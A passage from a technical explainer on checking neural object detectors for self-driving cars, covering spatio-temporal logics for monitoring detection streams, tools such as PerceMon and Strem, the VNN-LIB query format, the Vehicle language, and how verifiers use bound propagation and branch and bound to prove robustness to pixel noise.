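φ₁ U φ₂ at frame i = (φ₂ at i) OR ((φ₁ at i) AND (φ₁ U φ₂ at i + 1))

In the last frame, □φ has the value of φ, and φ₁ U φ₂ has the value of φ₂. For formulas without regions or stored frames, the tool needs only two values per subformula at any moment, one for the current frame and one for the next.

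The freeze operator adds a loop. The subformula Kept from the previous section requires an object to have the same class in later frames as in the stored frame. With frame 0 of the KITTI clip stored, the calculation for object 2 runs from left to right:

| Frame | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | cyclist | pedestrian | cyclist | pedestrian | cyclist | cyclist |
| Same class as in frame 0 | true | false | true | false | true | true |
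| Same class from this frame on | true | false | false | false | false | false |

The bottom right entry is the verdict on object 2. The tool then stores frame 1 and starts again from the end of the clip, repeating this until it has stored every frame once. That takes 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 steps for six frames and 20,100 for 200 frames, so doubling the clip's length roughly quadruples the number of steps.

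For object quantifiers, the tool evaluates the comparisons for every combination of objects, then joins the results with AND for ∀ and OR for ∃. With five objects and three nested variables, it checks 5³ = 125 combinations per step. It evaluates spatial terms using the same backward scheme, but each step produces a region instead of a truth value.

### What makes a check slow

Monitoring full STPL is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

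Formulas are hard to check when they use several stored frames together. If a requirement compares an object's confidence with its values in two earlier frames, a straightforward program has to try every pair of stored frames, or about 20,000 pairs in a recording of 200 frames. If the requirement uses three earlier frames, the program has to try about 1.3 million combinations.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues avoid this with a restricted class called almost arbitrarily nested (AAN) formulas. In an AAN formula, no time or object variable may appear inside the scope of another freeze operator. The first of these two formulas is AAN and the second is not:

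x₁.□(F − x₁ > 2 ∧ x₂.◇(τ − x₂ < 0.01))

x₁.□x₂.◇(F − x₁ > 2 ∧ τ − x₂ < 0.01)

In the first formula, the part that begins with "x₂." doesn't mention x₁, so the tool can evaluate that part once per frame, save the results and reuse them for every value of x₁. The class-change formula is also AAN because it stores only one frame. Another requirement is that an object which leaves the picture on the right may reappear only on the right during the next second. The formula for this requirement isn't AAN, because it stores two frames and uses both.

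For AAN formulas, the running time is at most proportional to

N^k × V × |φ| × n² × K × c

where N is the largest number of objects in a frame, k the number of nested object variables, V the number of stored-frame variables, |φ| the size of the formula and n the number of frames. K is the cost of one operation on regions, and c is the largest number of frames that a time limit in the formula covers. For any given formula the bound is polynomial in the number of frames and objects, but each further nested object variable multiplies it by N.

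K depends on how the program stores regions. The part of an image outside one box consists of up to four rectangles. If a program lists these rectangles, the region outside five boxes can need 4⁵ = 1,024 entries. A quadtree avoids this growth by dividing the image into quarters, and dividing those again, until each piece lies entirely inside or outside the region. The image's resolution limits the number of pieces.

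Hekmatnejad and colleagues timed the tool on a laptop, using recordings from the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset with at most 20 to 24 objects per frame. The table gives the times in seconds.

| Requirement | 25 frames | 50 frames | 100 frames | 200 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every object stays inside a given rectangle | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Some object moves right in the next frame | 0.132 | 0.519 | 2.76 | 11.31 |
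| No box ever changes (stored frame) | 1.25 | 4.13 | 16.32 | 63.52 |
| No box ever changes (regions over time) | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.119 | 0.176 |
| A vanished object was hidden by another (overlap of boxes) | 2.23 | 4.97 | 16.07 | 46.88 |
| A vanished object was hidden by another (distance of centres) | 1.16 | 2.73 | 10.41 | 33.69 |

The third and fourth rows express the same requirement. One formula compares each box with a stored one, while the other tests whether the union of an object's boxes over time equals their intersection. At 200 frames, the second formula is about 360 times faster to check, so the way a requirement is written can affect checking time more than the length of the recording does.

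A separate test used 25 frames and three nested object variables, so doubling the number of objects should multiply the time by 2³ = 8. The measured times for 5, 10, 20 and 40 objects were 0.06, 0.44, 2.4 and 20 seconds, which is close to this prediction.

At 25 frames per second, 200 frames last eight seconds, and the slowest check took eight times as long. If the checking time kept quadrupling whenever the recording doubled in length, one hour of video would take about five months to check. Hekmatnejad and colleagues acknowledge that very large datasets may be impractical to check without further optimisation, and they suggest first extracting the interesting stretches with a faster query language.

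### Checking while the vehicle drives

An online monitor cannot start from the last frame, so PerceMon, a tool by Balakrishnan and colleagues, accepts only STQL formulas that depend on a limited number of past frames (the history) and future frames (the horizon). It buffers only these frames, dropping the oldest when a new one arrives, and evaluates the formula for each frame once that frame's horizon has passed.

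A requirement about future frames delays the monitor's verdict by the length of its horizon. For example, the requirement that a cyclist's probability must not fall from above 70% to below 60% in the next five frames has a horizon of five frames. At 25 frames per second, the verdict comes 0.2 seconds late, and a car at 45 mph travels four metres in that time. Rewriting the requirement to refer to past frames removes the delay. The new version requires that if a cyclist's probability is below 60% now, it must not have been above 70% in any of the last five frames. It finds the same violations, and the monitor can report each one immediately.

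The property "an object keeps its class until it disappears" has no fixed horizon, and its past-time version has no fixed history, so an engineer who wants to use PerceMon must choose a limit. One frame of history is enough for an object that the detector finds in every frame, because any change of class shows up between neighbouring frames. The history must be longer for objects that vanish briefly and return under the same identifier.

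Balakrishnan and colleagues connected PerceMon to the CARLA driving simulator through the Robot Operating System (ROS), which lets separate programs exchange data by publishing messages on named channels. The simulator publishes camera images, YOLO publishes detections, a tracker adds identifiers, and PerceMon reads the result. None of these programs depends on how the others work internally, so the same monitor could run on a real vehicle that uses ROS.

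They simulated two situations in which neural detectors often fail, a cyclist crossing a dark road and a partly hidden pedestrian stepping out suddenly. One formula required smooth trajectories. The other, for consistent detection, required any object well inside the image with a confidence above 0.8 to have been in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7.

With two objects, PerceMon needed about 7 microseconds per frame for either formula. With five objects it needed 14 and 23 microseconds, and with ten objects 540 and 630. Even the last figure is under 2% of the 40 milliseconds between frames at 25 frames per second. But each formula has two nested object variables, so going from five objects to ten should have quadrupled the time, and instead it rose by factors of 39 and 27. These numbers are therefore a poor basis for estimating the time needed at a junction with 50 people. The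 experiment measured speed, and the results don't include a count of violations.

### Contradictions in detections and labels

The first applications used TQTL on the output of SqueezeDet and YOLO. *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (2019), by a team led by Anand Balakrishnan, compared the two detectors using TQTL and proposed it as an additional quality measure. Balakrishnan told USC Viterbi that developers could use the method to find errors faster and then use those errors to train the detector further.

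TQTL can give a formula a numerical score as well as a true-or-false result. Arizona State University's *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, a patent on the logic, defines this score to be positive if the recording satisfies the formula. For P > 0.6, a natural score is P − 0.6, so a probability of 0.57 gives −0.03. The score of an ∃ formula is the maximum score over the detected objects. STPL so far gives only true-or-false results.

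The patent also shows how engineers adjust a requirement after looking at violations. In place of a confident cyclist label, its cyclist formula accepts a pedestrian with a probability above 0.6 whose box centre lies within 40 pixels of the cyclist's earlier position. The patent's example recording satisfies this relaxed formula. The KITTI clip would still violate it in frame 1, where the cyclist's probability is 0.57 and the only pedestrian is about 340 pixels away. The relaxed formula allows confusion between cyclists and pedestrians, which may be reasonable for emergency braking but is less so for predicting a path, since cyclists move faster.

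Monitoring can also expose errors in human labels if the program treats them as detector output. Hekmatnejad and colleagues did this with the 21 labelled sequences of KITTI's tracking benchmark. Under their formula, a high-confidence object far from the image border may disappear in the next frame only if another object's box overlaps it. They used the formula to check the label "largely occluded", apparently by counting a car with this label as having disappeared.

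The checks found inconsistent labels in 17 of the 21 sequences. In one sequence of 390 images, the tool flagged three frames in less than two seconds. In each, the annotators had changed a car's label from "partly occluded" in the previous frame to "largely occluded", which was inconsistent with the other occlusion labels. A sequence counts towards the 17 if it has even one doubtful label, so the figure does not measure how many labels are wrong. Some of the alarms could also be false, because a tree or wall without a bounding box can hide a car.

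A second example comes from nuScenes, another public driving dataset. In one frame, a car is visible in the camera image but has no lidar points and no label. In the next frame, it has lidar points and a label. The formula requires that a car approaching in the current frame was already present, farther away, in the previous one, so the missing label violates it. If the car had never been labelled, the formula would have held and the check would have missed the omission.

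### Searching an archive

Spatial regular expressions are much faster to evaluate because they don't follow objects across frames. Anderson and colleagues implemented them in a tool called Strem, which replaces each condition on a frame, such as "a pedestrian's box overlaps a car's", with a single symbol. Standard text-search methods then turn the expression into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them.

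A frame can satisfy several conditions at once, so Strem tracks every state the automaton could be in. Another method would be to pick one object per frame and search each resulting string, but the number of strings grows exponentially with the length of the stream. Three frames with 2, 3 and 2 objects already yield 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 strings. Strem's offline running time grows linearly with the number of frames, while the time to check STPL formulas with stored frames grows quadratically.

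Anderson and colleagues searched the labels of the Woven Planet Perception dataset, which has 360 driving scenes, over 300,000 images and over 1.2 million labelled objects. A query for the longest stretches in which a pedestrian's box overlaps a cyclist's returned 62 matches. Another query, for a pedestrian overlapping a car, then a pedestrian with no overlap, then an overlap again, returned 336. In their benchmarks, Strem found over 20,000 matches within 296 milliseconds.

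The first query collects images in which a detector could easily confuse two classes, so that developers can add them to the training data. Its matches are not detector errors, and neither are the second query's. Because the second query can combine different pedestrians, Anderson and colleagues recommend checking such results with STPL. This fits the suggestion by Hekmatnejad and colleagues to use the faster language as a filter.

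Strem also works online. Each time a frame arrives, it searches backwards for the longest match that ends at that frame. The length of the pattern limits the search unless the query contains a star, in which case the engineer should set a maximum length to keep the time per frame predictable.

### Is ground truth unnecessary?

Skysong Innovations promotes TQTL as a way to locate poor perception without ground truth, and the 2019 comparison of YOLO and SqueezeDet makes a similar claim. Hekmatnejad and colleagues say that STPL can do this "in some cases".

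A program can find contradictions in a detector's output without looking at the image. If the detector labels an object a cyclist in one frame and a pedestrian 0.04 seconds later, at least one of the labels is wrong. But a detector that makes the same mistake in every frame produces no contradiction. Comparing two detectors can expose some of these mistakes, though not those that both detectors make. Hekmatnejad and colleagues cite work by Mallick and others that used TQTL in this way on pedestrian detection in extreme weather.

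Missing objects are a more serious problem, because a frame with no detections satisfies any "for all objects" formula. The KITTI clip violates the class-change formula, the limit on falling probabilities and, without the restriction to cars, the overlap formula. If a developer raised SqueezeDet's confidence threshold to 0.85, only the car with identifier 1 would remain, since every other detection has a probability of 0.80 or less. The clip would then satisfy all three formulas, although the detector would no longer report the cyclist or any of the pedestrians.

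A worse detector can pass a consistency check that a better one fails. In PerceMon's second scenario, a hidden pedestrian steps into view. A detector that never finds her satisfies the formula for consistent detection, while one that finds her at once, with a confidence of 0.85 and well inside the image, violates it because she was not in the previous frame.

"If … then" formulas can also be true because their condition never occurs, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. Three of the formulas that Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested on the KITTI clip hold for this reason:

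- One requires that a pedestrian with a probability above 0.8 remains a pedestrian with a probability above 0.7 for a second, without overlapping another box. The clip contains no such pedestrian. Object 2 comes closest in frame 4, with exactly 0.80. If the condition were "at least 0.8", the clip would violate the formula, because object 2 is a cyclist in frame 5.
- The occlusion formula applies only to objects far from the image border, and the clip has none.
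- The formula about objects leaving on the right never applies, because the tracker mixes up the identifiers. Object 3 jumps to the left before it disappears, so it does not count as having left on the right. Here a tracking error switches off a check that was meant to catch tracking errors.

A second formula can reveal this. For the first case it would be

◇∃id. (C(id) = pedestrian ∧ P(id) > 0.8)

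If this is false, the result of the original formula carries no information about the detector.

### Requiring that something is there

An existence clause makes an empty frame count as a violation. The weakest kind compares the detector's output with its earlier output. Hekmatnejad and colleagues require every newly detected object to be present in the next two frames, if those frames fall within one second. The KITTI clip violates this because object 4 is missing from frame 1. The clause catches flickering detections but not objects that the detector never finds. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would again remove the violation.

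In a staged test, the engineer knows what is in the scene. If a pedestrian is in view from second 4 to second 7, the requirement can be

x.□(4 ≤ τ − x ≤ 7 → ∃id. C(id) = pedestrian)

evaluated from the start of the recording. A detector that reports nothing now fails. However, one that misses the pedestrian and mistakes a signpost for a person passes, because the formula does not specify a position.

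For that, the object stream needs labelled boxes alongside the detections, an arrangement that STPL permits. Suppose labelled pedestrians have a class of their own, "true pedestrian". Then the requirement that the detector must find each pedestrian within half a second of her appearance is

□ ∀g@x. ((C(g) = true pedestrian ∧ ⊙w∀h. h ≠ g) → ◇(τ − x ≤ 0.5 ∧ ∃g₂ ∃d. (g₂ = g ∧ C(d) = pedestrian ∧ IoU(g₂, d) ≥ 0.5)))

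In this formula, g and g₂ are the same labelled pedestrian in two frames, d is a detection, and IoU is shorthand for a comparison of areas. The formula uses the identifier in the labels to match the pedestrian across frames, so the tracker's mistakes do not affect it. It also sets a deadline, which average precision cannot express. A detector that covered the image with pedestrian boxes of every size would also satisfy the formula, so a second formula must require every detected pedestrian to match a labelled one.

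A simulator can generate such labels automatically because it sets the pedestrian's position. For real video, people have to draw the boxes, and the KITTI results show that their labels also contain inconsistencies. When a recording violates the formula, an engineer still has to look at the frame to find out whether the detector or the annotator was wrong.

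## What can be required of a detector on a single image?

Unlike a monitor, a verifier needs the network itself, which it treats as a function f from pixel values to output numbers. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the usual form of a requirement as

∀x. P(x) → Q(f(x))

P describes the input set, such as all slightly noisy versions of one photograph, and Q describes acceptable output. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an image x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the requirement.

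The files that verifiers read describe what would count as a counterexample to the requirement. In the annual competition for these tools, an instance consists of such a description, a network and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The answer "unsatisfiable" therefore means that no image in the input set makes the network fail, which is the result an engineer hopes for.

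### Wrong class, wrong number, wrong place

For an image classifier, Q only has to compare the score of the correct class with the other scores. Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024) worked out what Q should be for a detector. In the formulas below, g is a labelled box, d a reported box, c its class, and τ the required IoU, usually 0.5.

| Failure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Wrong class | c(d) ≠ c(g) |
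| Misplaced box | IoU(g, d) < τ |
| Missed object | ∃g ¬∃d (c(d) = c(g) ∧ IoU(g, d) > τ) |
| Extra object | ∃d ∀g (c(d) ≠ c(g) ∧ IoU(g, d) < τ) |

The last formula allows some false detections. If the detector reports a second car on an empty stretch of road, the false box has the same class as the real car, so it doesn't count as extra under the formula. Replacing ∧ with ∨ fixes this.

IoU is awkward for a verifier because it contains a division. The area of the union is positive, so both sides can be multiplied by it:

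IoU(g, d) > τ ⇔ z > 0, where z = (area of intersection) − τ × (area of union)

If a detector shifts a 100-pixel square sideways by 30 pixels, the intersection is 7,000 and the union 13,000, so z, the intersection minus half the union, is 500 and the box passes. With a shift of 50 pixels, z is −2,500. Elboher, Raviv and colleagues extend the network with a few layers that calculate z from the box coordinates, so that the verifier only has to check the sign of one output. The condition, which they call linear, is linear only in the areas. Each area is the product of a width and a height that both depend on the image, and the verifier has to handle that product.

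### What the experiments proved

The first experiment ran the verifier on an unmodified detector, the medium version of YOLOv5, with 46 million parameters and 80 classes. The photographs had to be shrunk to 64 by 48 pixels because of memory limits. With noise of 0.01 per pixel, the verifier found images on which the box moved so far that its IoU fell below 0.5. Every run ended in a counterexample or a timeout, so the experiment produced no proofs.

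Appending the layers for z worked better, but the networks were much smaller, with only five or six layers. The verifier was α,β-CROWN, which first searches for a counterexample and then tries proof methods that need more and more computation.

| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Parameters | Correct class | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARD (runways seen from the air) | 224 × 224 | 1 | 16.9 million | – | 0.52 |
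| MNIST-OD (one handwritten digit on black) | 90 × 90 | 10 | 2.0 million | 98.4% | 0.864 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 64 × 64 | 43 | 2.0 million | 83.2% | 0.732 |

Each of these networks reports exactly one box per image, so a missed object, an extra object and a misplaced box are the same event, and z > 0 excludes all three. The researchers checked the class with a second query and accepted an image only if the verifier proved both. Their "misclassification" results therefore also count images with the right class but a misplaced box. If neither query refuted the requirement but at least one remained undecided, they doubled the time limit and tried again.

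They tested the first 100 images of each dataset at 17 noise levels, or 1,700 cases per dataset. The verifier proved more cases as the noise decreased. Raising the required IoU, τ, from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.7 also changed the results a great deal. On the traffic signs, the number of images with a counterexample rose from 4 to 28 to 58 with noise of 0.01, and the number of proofs fell from 100 to 84 to 55 with noise of 0.0001. Noise probably explains little of that second drop, because the mean IoU on unmodified images was only 0.73, so many boxes fall below 0.7 even without noise.

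The noise levels are also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one step between values in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004. Noise of 0.01 can therefore change a value by at most two steps, while noise of 0.0001 is less than one step, so the only 8-bit image in that input set is the original.

Elboher, Raviv and colleagues also compared their approach with a method by Cohen and others that uses bound propagation to compute a range for the IoU. The table shows how many cases each method proved, refuted and left undecided.

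| Method | MNIST-OD | LARD |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen, simple ranges, simple IoU | 102 / 0 / 578 | 61 / 0 / 659 |
| Cohen, simple ranges, tighter IoU | 182 / 0 / 498 | 90 / 0 / 630 |
| Cohen, tighter ranges, simple IoU | 207 / 0 / 473 | 235 / 0 / 485 |
| Cohen, tighter ranges, tighter IoU | 240 / 0 / 440 | 263 / 0 / 457 |
| Elboher and Raviv | 183 / 240 / 257 | 135 / 259 / 286 |

The paper concludes that its approach solves about 70% more cases than the runner-up. All of that advantage comes from counterexamples, which bound propagation alone cannot supply. The best version of the older method proved more cases than the new approach on both datasets, almost twice as many on LARD. It took about 0.01 seconds per case, while the new approach took 2.7 seconds on MNIST-OD and 1.6 on LARD. The LARD figures are slightly inconsistent. The last row of the table covers 680 cases and the other rows cover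 720, and the number of cases solved by the new approach is 434 in the text but 394 in the table.

### Two candidate boxes

Elboher, Raviv and colleagues could run separate queries for class and position because the requirement joins them with "and". If every image has the right class and every image has a well-placed box, every image has both. A requirement on several boxes usually contains an "or", which cannot be split this way.

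Suppose a toy detector outputs two candidate boxes for a photograph of a pedestrian. The input set contains versions of this photograph at different brightnesses, indexed by a number t that is 0 for the original and negative for darker versions. Each box has a confidence and a class margin, which is the pedestrian score minus the highest score for any other class.

| | Confidence | Class margin |
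|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 0.6 + 0.2t | 0.3 |
| Box 2 | 0.55 − 0.1t | 0.3 + 0.4t |

The requirement is that some box has the right class (a margin above 0) and a confidence of at least 0.5. A counterexample is a brightness at which both boxes fail. Each can fail in two ways, which gives four cases:

| Box 1 | Box 2 | Both fail if |
|---|---|---|
| low confidence (t < −0.5) | low confidence (t > 0.5) | never |
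| low confidence (t < −0.5) | wrong class (t ≤ −0.75) | t ≤ −0.75 |
| wrong class (never) | low confidence (t > 0.5) | never |
| wrong class (never) | wrong class (t ≤ −0.75) | never |

If t can range from −1 to 1, the second case is possible and the requirement fails. At t = −0.8, box 1 has a confidence of 0.44 and box 2 has a margin of −0.02. If t ranges only from −0.7 to 0.7, all four cases are impossible and the requirement is proved. A simpler method that checks a single box over the whole input set could not find this proof, because box 1 fails at t = −0.6 and box 2 fails at t = 0.6.

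If each of n boxes has two possible outcomes, there are 2ⁿ cases. That is about 3 × 10²⁹ for the 98 candidates of the original YOLO and 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 detections of YOLO26. If a box can also fail by being in the wrong place, there are 3ⁿ cases.

These numbers are upper limits and depend on how the requirement is worded. If the detector multiplies confidence and class probability into one score, the requirement "some box has a pedestrian score of at least 0.5" fails only when all n scores are below 0.5, which is a single case with n inequalities. The requirement that no box reaches 0.5 on an empty road has n cases, one for each box that could violate it.

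Another way round the explosion is to let the network do the combining, as in the calculation of z. Extra layers can compute

r = the maximum over all boxes of min(confidence − 0.5, class margin)

and proving r > 0 proves the requirement. Maximum and minimum need only the ReLU function that most networks already contain, because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). The alternatives still exist inside the network, but the verifier has to separate only those that its ranges leave open.

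Counting matches exactly is harder. To require that every reported box matches one labelled object and vice versa, Elboher, Raviv and colleagues needed a function that jumps from 0 to 1 when its input becomes positive. They approximated it with a steep curve and acknowledge that this makes the check incomplete. The curve also never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so a proof about the approximate count applies to the exact count only with a further argument.

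All these conditions apply to the candidates before non-maximum suppression (NMS). This makes no difference to the toy requirement if NMS treats each class separately and ranks boxes by confidence, since it then always keeps the most confident pedestrian box. It does matter once the requirement includes position, because NMS can delete a well-placed box in favour of a more confident but badly placed one.

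### VNN-LIB

Verifiers take a network in the ONNX format and a query in a common file format, VNN-LIB. VNN-LIB 1.0 numbers the inputs X0, X1 and the outputs Y0, Y1 and so on, and the query is a list of inequalities over these variables.

Cordeiro and colleagues report that a robustness query for a small image of a digit takes one line in mathematical notation but a couple of thousand lines in this format. Every input needs a lower and an upper bound, so the 448 by 448 colour image that the original YOLO processes would need 1.2 million bounds. Whoever writes the query also has to negate the requirement by hand, and a mistake there makes the verifier prove a different property.

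Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, list further defects of the first version. It had no exact grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible variants. It allowed one network with one input and one output. It didn't specify whether numbers were exact or rounded, and it had no formal definition of what a query means. The new version has a grammar, a type system and a mathematical semantics, which its developers checked for consistency in the proof assistant Agda. The toy query, for t between −0.7 and 0.7, looks like this after the line that states the version:

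```
(declare-network detector
  (declare-input  T      float32 [1])
  (declare-output Conf   float32 [2])
  (declare-output Margin float32 [2]))
(assert (>= T[0] -0.7))
(assert (<= T[0] 0.7))
(assert (or (< Conf[0] 0.5) (<= Margin[0] 0.0)))
(assert (or (< Conf[1] 0.5) (<= Margin[1] 0.0)))
```

The last two lines state that box 1 fails and that box 2 fails. With 98 boxes, the file would need 98 such lines, so it stays short even though the number of cases grows very quickly. Each pixel bound still needs its own assertion or comparison, because the language has no quantifiers or loops.

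A query can also constrain values inside the network or relate several networks. Ladner and colleagues list nonlinear operations among the additions, which matters for IoU because areas are products. The grammar has multiplication but no maximum, minimum or division. An engineer can avoid the division, as shown above, and replace the maxima and minima in the intersection with a list of alternatives. For a single box, "IoU is at most 0.5" becomes 20 alternatives. In four of them, the box lies entirely to the left of, to the right of, above or below the labelled one. Otherwise, the overlap's width is the smallest of four differences and its height is the smallest of four others, so at least one of the 16 products of a width difference and a height difference must be too small for the IoU to exceed 0.5.

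The types in VNN-LIB 2.0 can catch mistakes. Roy and colleagues show a sample network that outputs a bounding box as 16-bit integers and class scores as 32-bit floating-point numbers, and VNN-LIB 2.0 rejects any comparison between the two. But it leaves arithmetic to the rules of the network format, and a box of 200 by 200 pixels has an area of 40,000, which exceeds the largest signed 16-bit integer, 32,767. IoU is computed from areas, so a query about it would need the network to output the box in a wider type.

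Many verifiers calculate as if the network used exact real numbers, although the deployed network rounds. VNN-LIB 2.0 permits this only if the query declares its variables as "real". A query's author who does so accepts that the result may be unsound. Rounding matters most near a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a verifier reports a counterexample image with a confidence of 0.49999, but the competition's reference software computes 0.50003. Under the 2026 rules, the verifier keeps its points because the discrepancy is below 0.0001, but its counterexample doesn't invalidate another tool's proof.

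Every benchmark in the competition's main track had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version in 2026. The verifiers could parse most of these and fell back to version 1.0 for constructs they didn't support. The organisers want to drop version 1.0 next year.

### Vehicle

Vehicle is a programming language for writing such requirements at a higher level. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, describe how its compiler translates one specification into queries for a verifier, into a training objective for the network and into a statement that a proof assistant can use. The language has quantifiers and functions, so a definition like

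isClass x i = forall j . j != i => net x ! i > net x ! j

means "class i has the highest score on image x" for any number of classes. A specification can also name a dataset, and the compiler then produces queries for every image in it.

*Vehicle* (2022), an earlier paper on the tool, describes the steps of the translation. The compiler negates a property stated "for all" inputs, so the user doesn't have to do it by hand. It then rewrites "if … then … else" with simpler connectives and expands the result into alternatives, each of which becomes a separate query. For the toy detector, this yields the four cases in the table above. For 98 boxes, it would yield 2⁹⁸ queries, unless the network computes r itself. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) reports that compilation time grows linearly with the size of the input, which is different from the number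 of boxes.

Vehicle's main benefit for a detector may be how it handles units. Networks usually receive scaled pixel values, and a specification written directly for the network has to use that scale. In Vehicle, the user can include the scaling as a function, write "at most two steps out of 255" and leave the conversion to the compiler. A limit of 0.0001 would then appear as 0.0255 of a step, and a reader would notice that it allows no 8-bit image except the original. Vehicle does not enable verifiers to prove more, and P still has to describe images by their pixels.

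### Why video needs one copy per frame

A query about a single image evaluates the network once. The requirement "a cyclist in this frame is still a cyclist in the next" concerns the outputs for two images, f(x₁) and f(x₂), so the query has to contain the network twice, with x₁ and x₂ as separate inputs. With VNN-LIB 1.0, engineers merged the copies into one large ONNX file beforehand, so the file they verified was not the one in the vehicle. In VNN-LIB 2.0, they declare the network twice and mark the second declaration as "equal-to" the first, which lets the verifier reuse its deductions.

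Checking a formula over k frames requires k copies of the network in the query. "Always" becomes an "and" over the frames, and "eventually" becomes an "or". One second of video at 25 frames per second therefore requires 25 copies and, at YOLO's original resolution, 15 million input values. An "always" without a time limit cannot be written out this way, because the query must state the number of frames. The formula also has to establish which boxes in consecutive frames belong to the same cyclist, which adds alternatives for every pair of boxes.

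The input set P must state which images can follow which. If x₂ can be any image, the verifier will return an empty road as a counterexample in which the cyclist has vanished. If P allows independent noise on each of two recorded frames, copies of the network are unnecessary. The cyclist's label can change between the frames exactly if some noise on the first frame leaves the label as cyclist and some noise on the second does not, and two ordinary queries can check this. Copies are useful when the same disturbance, such as a scratch on the lens or a common change in brightness, affects all frames.

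Daggitt and colleagues avoid copies in an example where a small network steers a car in a crosswind, using the car's current and previous position readings, x and y. The verifier proves that, at any single step, if both readings are within 3.25 units of the centre of the road, then the network's output plus 2x − y lies between −1.25 and 1.25. A proof by induction in Agda then shows that the car never leaves the road, provided the wind changes by at most 1 unit per step and the sensor errs by at most 0.25. The induction works because a short formula gives the car's next position. A similar proof for a detector would need a formula that gives the next camera image.

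## How does a verifier prove that a detection survives pixel noise?

A verifier proves that a detection survives noise by passing ranges through the network instead of single values. If the output range for a pedestrian's score lies entirely above the threshold, the detection survives on every image in the input set.

### Ranges through a small network

The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP). It computes the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron from the ranges in the layer before. Take a toy network that sees only two pixels. Noise changes the first by a and the second by b, each between −1 and 1 step of brightness. The network has two neurons and one score:

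n₁ = ReLU(a + b)

n₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

score = 0.55 + 0.2 n₁ − 0.2 n₂

The sum a + b lies between −2 and 2, and ReLU cuts off the negative part, so n₁ lies between 0 and 2. The input of the second neuron lies between −3 and 1, so n₂ lies between 0 and 1. IBP combines the smallest n₁ with the largest n₂ to get a lower bound on the score of 0.55 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.35. If the threshold is 0.5, IBP cannot prove that the detection survives.

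The score actually never falls below 0.55. Neuron n₁ is 0 only when a + b is at most 0, and n₂ is 1 only when a + b is 2, so no image can produce both values. IBP allows this combination because it treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on the same pixels. The method is sound because its ranges always contain every possible value, but in a network with many layers the excess width accumulates until the final range is useless.

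### Linear bounds

CROWN, the method behind several leading tools, bounds each neuron's value from below and above with linear functions of the input.

Write s for a + b. For any slope α between 0 and 1, the line αs never exceeds n₁. The line (s + 2)/4 never falls below n₂, because it joins the neuron's values at the two ends of the range. Substituting both into the score gives

score ≥ 0.55 + 0.2αs − 0.05(s + 2) = 0.45 + (0.2α − 0.05)s

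The lower bound on the score depends heavily on α. With α = 0 it is 0.35, the same as with IBP. With α = 1 it is 0.15, which is worse than IBP. With α = 0.25 the terms in s cancel, and the score is at least 0.45 for every image in the set. CROWN picks its slopes by a fixed rule, while a refinement called α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the best bound.

Even the best slope leaves the toy network undecided, since 0.45 is still below the threshold.

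### Branch and bound

The remaining slack comes from the bend in each ReLU, which a straight line can only approximate. Branch and bound removes it by splitting the input set at a bend and computing new bounds for each part. Here one split, at the bend of n₂, is enough:

- If s ≤ 1, then n₂ = 0 and n₁ ≥ 0, so the score is at least 0.55.
- If s > 1, both neurons are positive, so n₁ = s and n₂ = s − 1, and the score is exactly 0.75.

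Both parts stay above 0.5, which proves the property. If a part is still undecided, the verifier splits it again. The competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses a technique (the β in its name) that feeds each split condition back into the linear bounds. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in 2026 again combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

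Only neurons whose input range includes zero need splitting, since the others already behave linearly. Splitting k such neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ parts. k depends on how the network is written as well as on what it computes. One competition benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites networks to have more neurons that need splitting without changing their outputs. The two best tools solved all 120 of its instances, while PyRAT solved 78%.

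Exponential growth is probably unavoidable in the worst case, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because fixing which neurons are positive and which are zero makes the network linear, and linear programming can then determine in polynomial time whether a counterexample with that pattern exists.

The second half is that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r" can all be true at once. A small network can encode a 3-SAT puzzle, with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. The clause above becomes the neuron ReLU(r − p − q), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so when every input is 0 or 1, it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Inputs such as 0.5 could also bring it to 1 without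 solving the puzzle, so a second output adds up ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) over all variables, which is zero only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1. An input with a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 then exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast complete verifier could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

This result concerns the hardest cases. The competition includes 100 networks that encode such puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

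### From coordinates to IoU

For a detector, bound propagation produces a range for each of the four box coordinates. The requirement concerns IoU, so a second step has to turn these ranges into a lower bound on IoU. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues studied two ways to do this in *Verification for Object Detection* (2024). Theirs is the older method in the previous section's comparison.

Suppose the true box has corners at (10, 10) and (50, 50). The detector predicts it perfectly on the original image, but under noise each predicted coordinate may move by up to 2 pixels. The first way applies interval arithmetic to every operation in the IoU formula:

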